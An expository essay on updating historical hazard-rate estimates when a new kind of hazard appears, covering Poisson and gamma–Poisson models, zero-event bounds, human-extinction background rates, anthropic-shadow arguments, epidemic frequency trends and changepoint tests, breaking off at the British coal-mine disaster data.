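# Updating historical hazard rates when a new kind of hazard appears

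## Hazard rates and the ways a new hazard changes them

A hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of time, usually per year. If a town has had 6 great fires in 120 years, the simplest estimate of its fire rate is 6/120, or 0.05 a year. A rate estimated from how often events happened in the past is called a base rate. Engineers use base rates to decide how high to build a sea wall, and insurers use them to set premiums. This method works well as long as the future resembles the past. It becomes less reliable when a new hazard appears, such as a weapon or an industrial practice that did not exist during the period the data cover. The forecaster then has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

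Every base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the one in hand. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a car insurer, which might start from all the drivers in a city and then narrow the class by age or type of car. It argues that existential risk from AI (the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) has no reference class at all. Any new cause of harm presents some of this difficulty because no past case includes it, though past cases may include most of the surrounding circumstances.

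The standard model for rare events is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a given average rate, written λ (lambda). Independence means that a disaster is as likely after a quiet century as it is a month after the last disaster. Dion-Blanc, Hawat and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple Change-Point Detection for Poisson Processes*, describe it as the simplest and most fundamental model of events scattered in time, and list volcanology, epidemiology and the study of cyber-attacks among the fields that rely on it. Real hazards are often not independent. Earthquakes, for example, have aftershocks. Statisticians model such hazards with "self-exciting" processes, in which each event raises the rate for a while.

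Under a Poisson process with rate λ, the chance of no event in t years is exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−λt). At a rate of 0.02 a year, the expected number of events in 30 years, λt, is 0.6. The chance of no event is exp(−0.6), or about 55%, so the chance of at least one is about 45%. This probability is lower than the expected number of events because some 30-year periods contain two or more events.

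All this assumes that λ is constant. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the events, so old and new data no longer share one rate. A changepoint is the date at which a statistical model places such a break. In the model that Dion-Blanc and colleagues use, the rate is constant between changepoints, and the best-fitting rate for each interval is the number of events in it divided by its length. The abrupt change in rate is a simplification, since most new technologies take years to spread.

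### Updating a rate as events come in

Suppose for the moment that nothing has broken and the forecaster only wants to refine a rate as data arrive. Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the data, and a posterior, the distribution after them. For Poisson events the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. Its height at any rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ). The probability of n events in T years is proportional to λ^n × exp(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+n−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. The posterior mean is therefore

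(a + n) / (b + T).

The parameter a works like a count of events already seen, and b like a count of years already observed. The update adds the new events to a and the new years to b.

*Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Kelly and Smith, 2009), a course for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, works through a real case of estimating how often a nuclear plant loses grid power and must fall back on diesel generators. The prior, based on industry-wide data, has a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 years, so its mean is 0.036 losses a year. The plant had 1 loss in 9.2 years. That record alone would suggest a rate of 0.109, three times the industry figure. The posterior mean is (1.58 + 1) / (43.96 + 9.2), or 0.049. The one event has raised the estimate by about a third, but the rate is still quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.011 to 0.11.

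The estimate moved so little because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the rate in the new data, with weights b/(b + T) and T/(b + T). In the power example, the prior has a weight of 83% and the plant's own history 17%. A prior with a small b loses weight much faster as data accumulate. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, modelled coal-mining disasters week by week with a = b = 1, which is equivalent to one imaginary disaster in one imaginary week, so a few months of real data far outweigh it. If the prior instead represents 200 years of observation, a decade of new data has a weight of 10/210, or less than 5%, no matter how many events occur in that decade.

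When the rate is constant, this slowness keeps the forecaster from overreacting to a run of bad luck. After a structural break it is a problem, because the formula combines the old years with the new ones without checking whether they have the same rate.

### Four events in 200 years, then one in ten

In a hypothetical region, 4 disasters of a certain kind occur over 200 years. Then a new cause of the same kind of disaster appears, and 1 more disaster occurs in the next 10 years. The hazard rate can be calculated in three ways, all arithmetically correct.

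| Data used | Calculation | Rate per year | Chance of at least one event in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record only | 4 ÷ 200 | 0.020 | 18% |
| Everything pooled | 5 ÷ 210 | 0.024 | 21% |
| Only the years since the new cause appeared | 1 ÷ 10 | 0.10 | 63% |

The gamma–Poisson update gives the same pooled figure if the forecaster uses the old record as the prior, with a = 4 and b = 200. Suppose the true rate has risen to 0.10 and disasters keep arriving once a decade. The pooled estimate would then take 200 years from the break to reach 0.06, only halfway from the old rate to the new one.

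The figure of 0.10 has the opposite weakness, because it rests on a single event. If that event had come a few months later, after the end of the decade, the same calculation would give a rate of zero. A formal test is needed to judge whether 1 event in 10 years is evidence of a break at all. Any blend of old and new data needs a reason for its weights, and that reason has to come partly from knowing what the new hazard does.

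### Adding a cause, worsening a condition, introducing a safeguard

If a new cause acts independently of the old ones, the total hazard rate is the old rate plus the rate from the new cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats dangerous new technology in this way. In its model, humanity enters a "time of perils" in which people face an extra annual risk of death, the "peril rate", on top of ordinary mortality. The paper derives this rate from forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The model also gives the perilous period a constant chance of ending each year, so a modest forecast for the century can be consistent with a very high annual rate while the danger lasts. For example, a forecaster who expected a pandemic every year during the period, and a 90% chance each year of the period ending, would expect only about one pandemic by 2100.

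When a change is purely additive, the old record of 4 events in 200 years is still just as useful for estimating the rate from the old causes, so the forecaster only has to estimate the new term. Hydrologists do something similar on rivers where both snowmelt and rainstorms cause floods. They fit a separate curve to each kind of flood and then combine the two.

A new condition, such as famine, multiplies rates that already exist. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that the worst epidemics struck populations already weakened by famine, and that political turmoil or changes in climate set off many of the epidemics and famines on record. After such a change, the old record is no longer a good guide to the level of the rate, but the ratios between rates may stay the same. If one district used to have four times as many epidemics as another, it may well continue to.

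Adding and multiplying can produce very different forecasts. Suppose one town has a hazard rate of 0.01 a year and its neighbour 0.04. A new hazard appears in both, and good data from the first town show that its rate has risen to 0.03. If the new hazard is an independent cause that adds 0.02 a year, the neighbour's rate should now be 0.06, but if it triples the existing rate, the neighbour's should be 0.12. The first town's data fit both explanations equally well, so the forecaster has to choose based on the mechanism or collect data from the second town. Epidemiologists face the same choice when they apply the radiation risks of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors to populations with different cancer rates. One well-known approach carries the extra risk over as a ratio for thyroid cancer and as a difference for breast cancer.

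Safeguards, by contrast, lower hazard rates. Adams and MacKay modelled British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. These explosions became rarer towards the end of the nineteenth century. Adams and MacKay marked the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 on their chart as a possible cause, but their method doesn't test whether it was. How much of the old record a forecaster can still use depends on how the safeguard works. If it eliminates one cause, the forecaster can remove the events due to that cause and keep the rest. If it makes every kind of accident less likely, the old rate becomes an upper bound, provided that no new danger has appeared at the same time. Often one has, because people tend to introduce safeguards in response to new dangers.

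Changepoint methods usually ignore these differences. Adams and MacKay assume that the rates before and after a changepoint are independent, so once their model has placed a break, the earlier data contribute nothing to the estimate of the current rate. That is a reasonable default when the analyst knows nothing about where the data come from. An analyst who knows that the new cause adds to the old ones without changing them would be discarding good evidence about the old causes.

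### Severity, reporting and exposure

A hazard can also change in severity, meaning the size of the loss when an event happens. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss per event. If events become half as frequent but cause three times the loss on average, the expected yearly loss rises by half, and a forecaster who only counts events would mistake this for an improvement.

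Changes in frequency and severity are hard to distinguish in practice, because most records include only events above some threshold. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 catastrophes since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of the population cuts the rate to 0.2%. If a new weapon made wars deadlier but no more common, more wars would cross the threshold, and the recorded rate of catastrophes would rise even though the frequency of wars had not changed.

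Some apparent changes in a hazard rate come from changes in how completely events are recorded. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of events recorded. If the hypothetical 200-year record missed half of the disasters, about 8 occurred, the old rate was about 0.04 per year, and part of the apparent rise since then comes from better record-keeping.

Growth in exposure, the stock of things that could suffer a loss, has a similar effect. If the region now has five times as many towns as it had on average during the old record, and each town is as safe as before, the rate for the region rises from 0.02 to 0.10. That matches the figure for the last decade without any new cause. The usual remedy is to count events per unit of exposure, but the choice of unit matters. In an exercise from Kelly and Smith, a plant loses its feedwater twice in 20 calendar years, but its reactor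 was running for only 17.3 of them. The rate is 0.10 per calendar year and 0.12 per year of operation. The rate per year of operation is the better guide for a plant that will run more of the time. The threshold in the coal-mine data raises the same problem, because if a mine sends more men underground on each shift, more of its explosions will kill at least ten, even if the number of explosions stays the same.

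### The uniformitarian assumption

The belief that rates stay the same until somebody shows otherwise has a long history in geology. William Whewell coined the word "Uniformitarians" in 1832 for the followers of Charles Lyell (Dresow 2026, *Lyell, interrupted*). Lyell's *Principles of Geology* built on the work of James Hutton and John Playfair, and explained the Earth's past by causes that people can still see at work. *Uniformitarianism* (Craig 2024) separates this basic method from a broader doctrine, which adds that the processes have always run at constant rates.

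In 1965 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould distinguished "methodological" uniformitarianism, which holds that nature's laws are constant, from "substantive" uniformitarianism, which holds that rates and conditions are constant. The two are easy to confuse, and Gould later accused Lyell of passing off the second as part of the first. Dresow replies that Lyell's better readers were never fooled. Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, accepted constant laws but held that far more intense causes had acted at intervals in the past. Adam Sedgwick objected in 1831 that Lyell's theory assumed people had already witnessed every way in which nature had ever combined its elements. Thomas Henry Huxley compared the Earth to a clock whose pendulum swings evenly but whose hammer, driven by the same machinery, might strike at irregular intervals and set off a barrel of gunpowder.

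Sedgwick's objection applies almost unchanged to new hazards. The laws of physics and the biology of infection can stay the same while people combine materials, machines and organisms for the first time, so constant laws do not guarantee a constant hazard rate.

In forecasting, a uniformitarian prior is the starting assumption that a hazard rate today equals its rate over the long past. Most people who reason this way would say they are going by the base rate. It is a useful starting point because it keeps forecasters from treating every novelty as a coming catastrophe. In 1917, the geologist Joseph Barrell similarly thought uniformitarianism useful only as a baseline for measuring actual rises and falls.

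## What a long quiet record establishes

Before using the old rate as a baseline, a forecaster has to know how precisely the old record determines it, and for which causes. Dividing events by years gives a poor estimate when there have been no events, because the result is zero and few people believe that 200 quiet years make a disaster impossible.

### From no events to a rate

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way round this. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes it as the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of how repeated observations support a generalisation. After S events in T trials, the rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that the next trial will produce an event. It assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, which has the same effect as adding one event and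 one non-event to the record. After 200 years without a disaster, the chance of one next year is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

A year is an arbitrary choice of trial, however. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. The first treats the decade as one trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The second treats each year as a trial and multiplies the yearly chances, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, to get 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because the first started with a prior chance of 1/2 for a quiet decade and the second with 1/11.

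If the trials become shorter and shorter, the answer settles down. The chance of no event in the next t years, after S events in T years, becomes

(1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

This is the gamma–Poisson update with a = 1 and b = 0, which adds one imaginary event to the record but no imaginary years. For the region with 4 disasters in 200 years, it gives a 22% chance of at least one more in the next decade. With no disasters in those 200 years, the chance would be about 5%.

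The imaginary event has little effect on the estimate when the record is long, but largely determines it when the record is short. The rule would give a bridge that has stood for one day an even chance of falling on the second. New hazards, like the bridge, often combine a short record with good reason to expect a long wait, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs badly in such cases.

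### The rule of three

Sometimes a forecaster needs only an upper limit on the rate. If events follow a Poisson process with rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−λT). This chance is 0.05 when λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/T would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of producing no events, so 3/T serves as a 95% upper limit, known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a version of this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new endoscopic procedures. After n operations without a given complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n.

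For 200 quiet years the ceiling is 0.015 a year. Similar calculations give about 4.7/T after one event and 9.2/T after four, so the hypothetical region's old record is consistent with a rate of up to 0.046, more than twice the simple estimate of 0.02. If investigators trace the one disaster of the last ten years to an old cause, the new cause has a clean record of only ten years. The ceiling on its rate is then 0.3 a year, fifteen times the old estimate for all causes together. The 200 earlier years cannot lower this ceiling, because the new cause did not exist then.

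Background knowledge might lower the upper limit that a clean record puts on a risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. With so little data, none of the Bayesian priors meant to express ignorance is neutral, and their 95% upper limits range from 1.8% down to almost zero.

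Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on the old agent, centred on its risk of 0.15%, with a 5% chance that the new risk is more than five times as high. After the 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%. Starting from the old agent is sensible, but a sevenfold fall is hard to justify. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted. The estimate falls so far because the fitted curve puts more than half of its probability on risks below one in ten million, which the two stated judgements did not require. Anyone who borrows a rate from an older hazard should check the whole shape of the prior, as well as its average.

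A ceiling can also mislead when it is used in a later calculation. For example, a cautiously high figure for a test's false-positive rate makes a person who tests positive seem less likely to be ill. One of the three authors had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

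*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when analysts combine several such ceilings. Take ten possible causes of disaster, none of which has struck in 200 years. Each has a ceiling of 0.015, so the ceilings sum to 0.15. But the ten together have also had no events in 200 years, so the ceiling on their combined rate is still 0.015. It is better to pool the causes that have had no events first and then apply the rule once.

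### Where the record starts

The starting date affects these results more than one would expect from the formulas. Historians often begin a series with the first disaster they know of, which guarantees that the series contains at least one. Sevilla and Erdil recommend not counting that first disaster. If the 200-year record began with the first of its four disasters, excluding it lowers the estimated chance of another in the next decade from 22% to 18%.

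They also estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. They get 52% using only the most recent such earthquake, 62% using the last three, and 56% using fourteen going back to 1906. These estimates are close because large earthquakes are fairly frequent in Chile.

Average losses can move much further. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) criticises an influential estimate that epidemics of animal origin kill an average of 3.3 million people a year. The data behind the estimate begin in 1918, the year of the great influenza pandemic, and including that pandemic raises the average almost tenfold. Leaving the pandemic out would discard the most important event in the data, so a longer record is the better remedy if the older years are still comparable.

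### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) treats humanity's survival so far as a long quiet record and uses it to bound the rate of extinction from natural causes. Survival time reflects the combined risk from all natural causes, including any that nobody has identified. Adding up the risks from known dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could miss some.

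In their model, the extinction rate is a constant μ (mu) per year, so the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). Treated as a function of μ, this is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed survival is at each possible rate. At a very low rate, such as one in a hundred million per year, the likelihood is close to 1. They then look for the rate at which it drops to a small fraction of that value.

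With a fraction of 1/10 and fossils of anatomically modern humans about 200,000 years old, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Set exp(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1.
2. Take logarithms: μ × 200,000 = ln 10 = 2.303.
3. Divide: μ = 2.303/200,000 = 0.0000115 a year, or about 1 in 87,000.

For near certainty, they use a fraction of one in a million. The logarithm is then 13.8, and the bound is 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% a century. The rule of three, which uses a fraction of 5%, would give 1 in 67,000 a year.

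An older starting point tightens the bound in proportion.

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual bound, likelihood 1/10 | Annual bound, likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
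| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The first row is safer than the last because the last depends on a stronger assumption, that earlier members of the genus faced about the same extinction rate as modern humans. The last row also equates the survival of a lineage with the survival of a species, although several species of *Homo* died out along the way.

None of these figures is the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and someone with strong independent grounds for expecting a high rate could still believe the rate is high.

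The fossil record of other species provides a partial check. The highest mammal figure that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Most of the others are well below 1 in a million. All of them fit the bounds based on 200,000 years, but the highest exceeds the 1-in-870,000 bound. A lineage facing the highest rate would have had only about a 3% chance of lasting 2 million years. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant rate, the shorter figure implies an annual risk of about 1 in 890,000. These comparisons make the weaker bounds credible but are a reason to treat the strictest one with some care.

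The rates of known catastrophes are also consistent with the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. Eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material would exceed it if each one caused extinction, since by one estimate they happen about every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past 2 million years. The larger volcanic episodes associated with mass extinctions happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

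### The record that survivors find

Unlike earthquakes and fires, extinction can never appear in an observer's own past. If intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, any who exist will have a long record of survival, even if most similar species died out early. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of all who faced a danger.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this might weaken their bound. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own history, and then recalculated the likelihood given that humanity got there before going extinct. They did this with four models of the step:

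- a single chance event with a constant rate;
- a single event that becomes more likely over time, for instance as populations grow;
- a series of chance events that must happen in order;
- a fixed waiting time, with no element of chance.

In the first model, the bias changes neither bound by as much as a factor of two, however slow the step is. A quick step barely changes the original likelihood, while an extremely slow one brings it close to (1 + μt) × exp(−μt). Setting this expression to 0.1 gives μt = 3.89 instead of 2.30, which moves the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The near-certain bound moves less, by a factor of 1.2.

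The limit exists because high extinction rates leave time only for quick successes. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step typically takes a million. A few lucky species will still complete the step, but after only about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists will find a short history, whereas humans find a long one. The second and third models behave the same way unless their settings make early success almost impossible.

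The fixed waiting time removes those quick successes. If observers always need τ (tau) years, the likelihood becomes exp(−μ(t − τ)), and only the years after τ count as evidence. With τ at 190,000 years, the 1-in-87,000 bound weakens to about 1 in 4,300, and with τ at 200,000 years there is no bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this last model as implausible. If extinctions occurred on average once every 10,000 years, the probability of humanity surviving for 200,000 years would be exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion. They argue that anyone who accepts such luck should also allow that science could have started unusually early. Archaeology gives this argument some support. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of such behaviour in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. That is a large spread for a process supposedly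 on a fixed schedule, though it concerns a much earlier stage than science.

### The anthropic shadow

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argued that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because no observer could have found otherwise. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) used its title phrase for the possible histories that nobody could be alive to observe. It argued that this shadow leads scientists to underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares when their estimates rest mainly on traces left on Earth. For example, an impact within the last million years by an object 100 kilometres across could not appear in any human record.

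In the simplest model by Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe happens with probability P in a single period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among histories with survivors, the share containing a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this share is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as large. That ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they concluded that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

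The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it addresses the wrong problem. It is a way to predict what survivors will see when P is known, whereas a forecaster has to estimate P from what survivors have seen. For example, suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of a catastrophic eruption is 1/2 in each period, and 100,000 safer ones, where it is 1/11. On both kinds of planet, life has a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption.

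| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,104 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

On the 139 dangerous planets that are still inhabited, the average record shows one eruption in 11 periods, which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. But such planets are scarce, so someone who finds one eruption in 11 periods is about 70 times as likely to be on a safer planet, where 1/11 is the correct rate, as on a dangerous one. Long survival is evidence of a low rate, and in Thomas's analysis that evidence exactly cancels the bias.

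Survivorship bias arises when someone selects a sample from known survivors. Nobody selected humanity that way, but the bias is real in other settings. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their reaching 100. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, the diet would look very good. Similarly, a historian who collects disaster records only from towns that still exist will miss the towns that disasters destroyed, and so will underestimate the rate of disasters.

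Thomas applies the same criticism to the four models above. They assume that humanity reached the stage of science and count only the 200,000 years as evidence about μ. But reaching that stage required survival, so it is also evidence about μ. With all the evidence included, the likelihood is exp(−μt) multiplied by the chance that observers would appear within t years. The second factor does not depend on μ, so it cannot favour one extinction rate over another. The original bounds therefore hold even under the fixed waiting time.

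This reply assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will ever live, and philosophers disagree about such cases. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion under both of the main rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Thomas has the stronger case, because the opposing argument leaves out part of the evidence. Even a reader who sides with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues has to loosen the natural extinction bound by less than a factor of two, unless observers could not have appeared much earlier than they did.

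### Natural pandemics and changed conditions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note a more serious restriction, which is that the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. If the rate has varied, survival limits only its average over the whole period, and a recent rise hardly affects that average. An extinction risk of 1% a year that began a century ago would add only 1 in 200,000 per year to the average over 200,000 years. That is well within the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, so the bound alone does little to constrain estimates of the risk from new technologies.

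Natural pandemics fall between old and new hazards. The pathogens still come from nature, but a disease that would once have died out with an isolated band of hunter-gatherers can now cross the world by air. Larger and denser populations also give it more people to infect, while medicine and sanitation reduce the risk. The long record contains almost no evidence on whether these changes together have raised or lowered the risk.

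A long quiet record can still show how much the risk would have to have risen for a claim about the present to be true. If someone claims that natural disease now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have raised the risk at least 14-fold from the 1-in-14,000 bound, or 870-fold from the strictest bound of 1 in 870,000. These are minimum factors, since the bounds cover all natural causes and disease is only one of them. The claim may still be true, but its defender has to explain the increase. Published judgements are far lower. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a median of 0.05% by 2100 from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, and an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of 0.01% over the next century for a somewhat broader category of existential risk. Ord's figure works out at about 1 in a million a year, just under the strictest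 bound, but this does not confirm his estimate, because the bound describes older conditions.

Epidemics that did not cause extinction have left a much richer record. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) gathers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 with a known duration and death toll, it calculates intensity, or deaths per year divided by world population. A single curve fits these intensities across almost four orders of magnitude. The curve is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events remain fairly likely. Among severe epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The number of epidemics per year, by contrast, varied ninefold and showed clear trends.

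They therefore kept the curve fixed and let the frequency change. When the 1918 influenza struck, the expected interval between epidemics that intense was 91 years. At the frequency of 2000 to 2019, the interval is 400 years. If new diseases emerge three times as often in the coming decades, which they consider consistent with recent trends, it falls to 127 years.

The fixed curve is the weak point in these projections. It comes from epidemics before 1945, which Marani and colleagues chose because vaccines and effective treatments had not ended them. Those epidemics also came before mass air travel. If travel now turns moderate outbreaks into severe ones, the curve has changed, and counting outbreaks won't reveal the change. If modern medicine has made most outbreaks milder, 400 years is too short an interval.

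Epidemic counts also depend on how an epidemic is defined. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* (2026) reports 1,185 epidemic events between 1990 and 2019, with rising frequency in many low- and middle-income countries. Marani and colleagues found only 476 epidemics in the four centuries since 1600, partly because they merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake a change in definition for an enormous rise in epidemics.

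Assuming a constant rate gives poor estimates of epidemic risk. Marani and colleagues found that this assumption puts the interval between epidemics like that of 1918 at 235 years, whatever the date. Compared with their estimates that let the rate change, this understated the risk in 1918 by a factor of about 2.6 and overstates it today by a factor of 1.7. If new diseases begin to emerge three times as often, it will understate the risk again.

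## Testing event counts for a change in rate

Even when the rate is constant, some decades have many events and some centuries have few. Before concluding that the rate has changed, a forecaster should work out how often chance alone would produce a record like the one observed. The calculation is short if the date of the suspected change is known from outside the data, such as the year of a law or an invention. If the date is unknown, the forecaster has to estimate it from the same events, which weakens the evidence. Someone who monitors events as they happen also has to decide after each one whether to report a change.

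### When the date is known

In the hypothetical region, the new cause appeared 10 years ago, and the full record now holds 5 disasters in 210 years. The test uses a property of the Poisson process that Shearer and Stark (2012) also use in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*. If the rate is constant and the total number of events is given, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, independently of the others. Each of the 5 disasters would therefore have a 10/210, or 1/21, chance of falling in the last decade. The chance that none would is (20/21)^5, or 0.78, so the chance of at least one under a constant rate is 0.22.

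One more disaster would change the answer considerably.

| Disasters in the last 10 years | Total in 210 years | Chance of at least that many under a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.003 |

The old rate of 0.02 is an estimate based on four events, so a test of whether the last decade is surprising at that rate should allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. Touati, Naylor and Main (2016), in *Detection of change points in underlying earthquake rates*, simulated 500 records of 1,000 events each, with no change in rate, and compared the second half of each record with the rate in the first half. A test that treated the first-half rate as exactly known reported a change in 78 records (16%), although its nominal error rate was 5%. A formula that allows for uncertainty in both halves kept the error rate close to 5%, but it assumes large counts. For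 2 disasters in 10 years after 4 in 200, it gives a probability of 10%, whereas the exact binomial calculation gives 3%.

A result of 0.22 does not show that the rate stayed the same. If the rate had risen to 0.10, the chance of two or more disasters in the first decade would be only 26%, so the test, at the usual 5% level, would miss this fivefold increase about three times in four. The chance of detecting it would be 32% after 20 years and 57% after 40.

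A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the same decade. The probability of exactly one disaster in ten years is 0.37 at a rate of 0.10 per year and 0.16 at a rate of 0.02, so the record is 2.2 times as likely at the higher rate. A forecaster who had given the higher rate a 10% chance and the old rate 90% should now give the higher rate 20%, even though the binomial test alone would not treat the decade as unusual.

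### When the date is unknown

Raftery and Akman proposed the standard Bayesian model for an unknown date in 1986. Gupta and Baker (2016), in *Estimating Spatially Varying Event Rates with a Change Point using Bayesian Statistics*, set it out in full for earthquakes that people may have caused. The record runs from time 0 to time T and contains n events. The rate is λ1 until an unknown date τ and λ2 afterwards. If N(τ) is the number of events up to τ, the likelihood of the record is

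λ1^N(τ) × exp(−λ1τ) × λ2^(n−N(τ)) × exp(−λ2(T−τ)).

This is the Poisson likelihood applied twice, once on each side of the break. The model treats every date as equally likely beforehand and gives each rate a gamma prior with parameters a and b. Averaging over all possible values of the two rates leaves a posterior for the date alone, proportional to

Γ(a + N(τ)) × Γ(a + n − N(τ)) ÷ [(b + τ)^(a+N(τ)) × (b + T − τ)^(a+n−N(τ))].

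Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. A computer evaluates the expression on a fine grid of dates and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives a probability for each possible date of the break, and distributions for the rates before and after it.

All this assumes that a break occurred. To test whether one did, Gupta and Baker divide the likelihood of the constant-rate model by that of the changepoint model, averaging each over its unknown parameters. This ratio, the Bayes factor, favours a change when it is below 1. Analysts typically want a value below 0.01 before accepting a change, or above 100 before accepting a constant rate. Gupta and Baker require a value below 0.001, partly because they test many locations and some would look unusual by chance. The averaging penalises the changepoint model for its flexibility because, as Touati and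 colleagues explain, a model with more parameters may achieve a better best fit but also has many more parameter combinations that fit badly.

Gupta and Baker use a = 0.5 and b = 0, which gives a prior whose total over all possible rates is infinite. This leaves the Bayes factor with an arbitrary multiplier. Following Raftery and Akman, they choose the multiplier so that the Bayes factor is exactly 1 when the record contains a single event, halfway through.

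Suppose the hypothetical region's first four disasters came in years 40, 80, 120 and 160, and the fifth in year 205. The Bayes factor is then about 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way. If two disasters had instead come in the last decade, in years 203 and 207, it would be about 0.44, favouring a change by 2.3 to 1. The known-date test gave a p-value of 0.03 for the same pattern, which many researchers would report as significant. The Bayesian result is weaker because the model allows for breaks at any date, in either direction and of any size.

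Having few events also makes it hard to date a change in rate. Dion-Blanc and colleagues prove that, under the standard likelihood and some related measures of fit, the best-fitting changepoint always falls at an event or immediately before one. When disasters are decades apart, the estimated date can therefore be years off if the real cause arrived in the middle of a quiet spell.

### The British coal-mining disasters

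The most familiar test case for these methods is the record of deadly British coal-mine explosions that Adams and MacKay used. The *coal* dataset in R Documentation lists 191 explosions between March 1851 and March 1962. Of these, 127 occurred in the 41 years to the end of 1891 (3.1 a year) and 64 in the following 71 years (0.9 a year).

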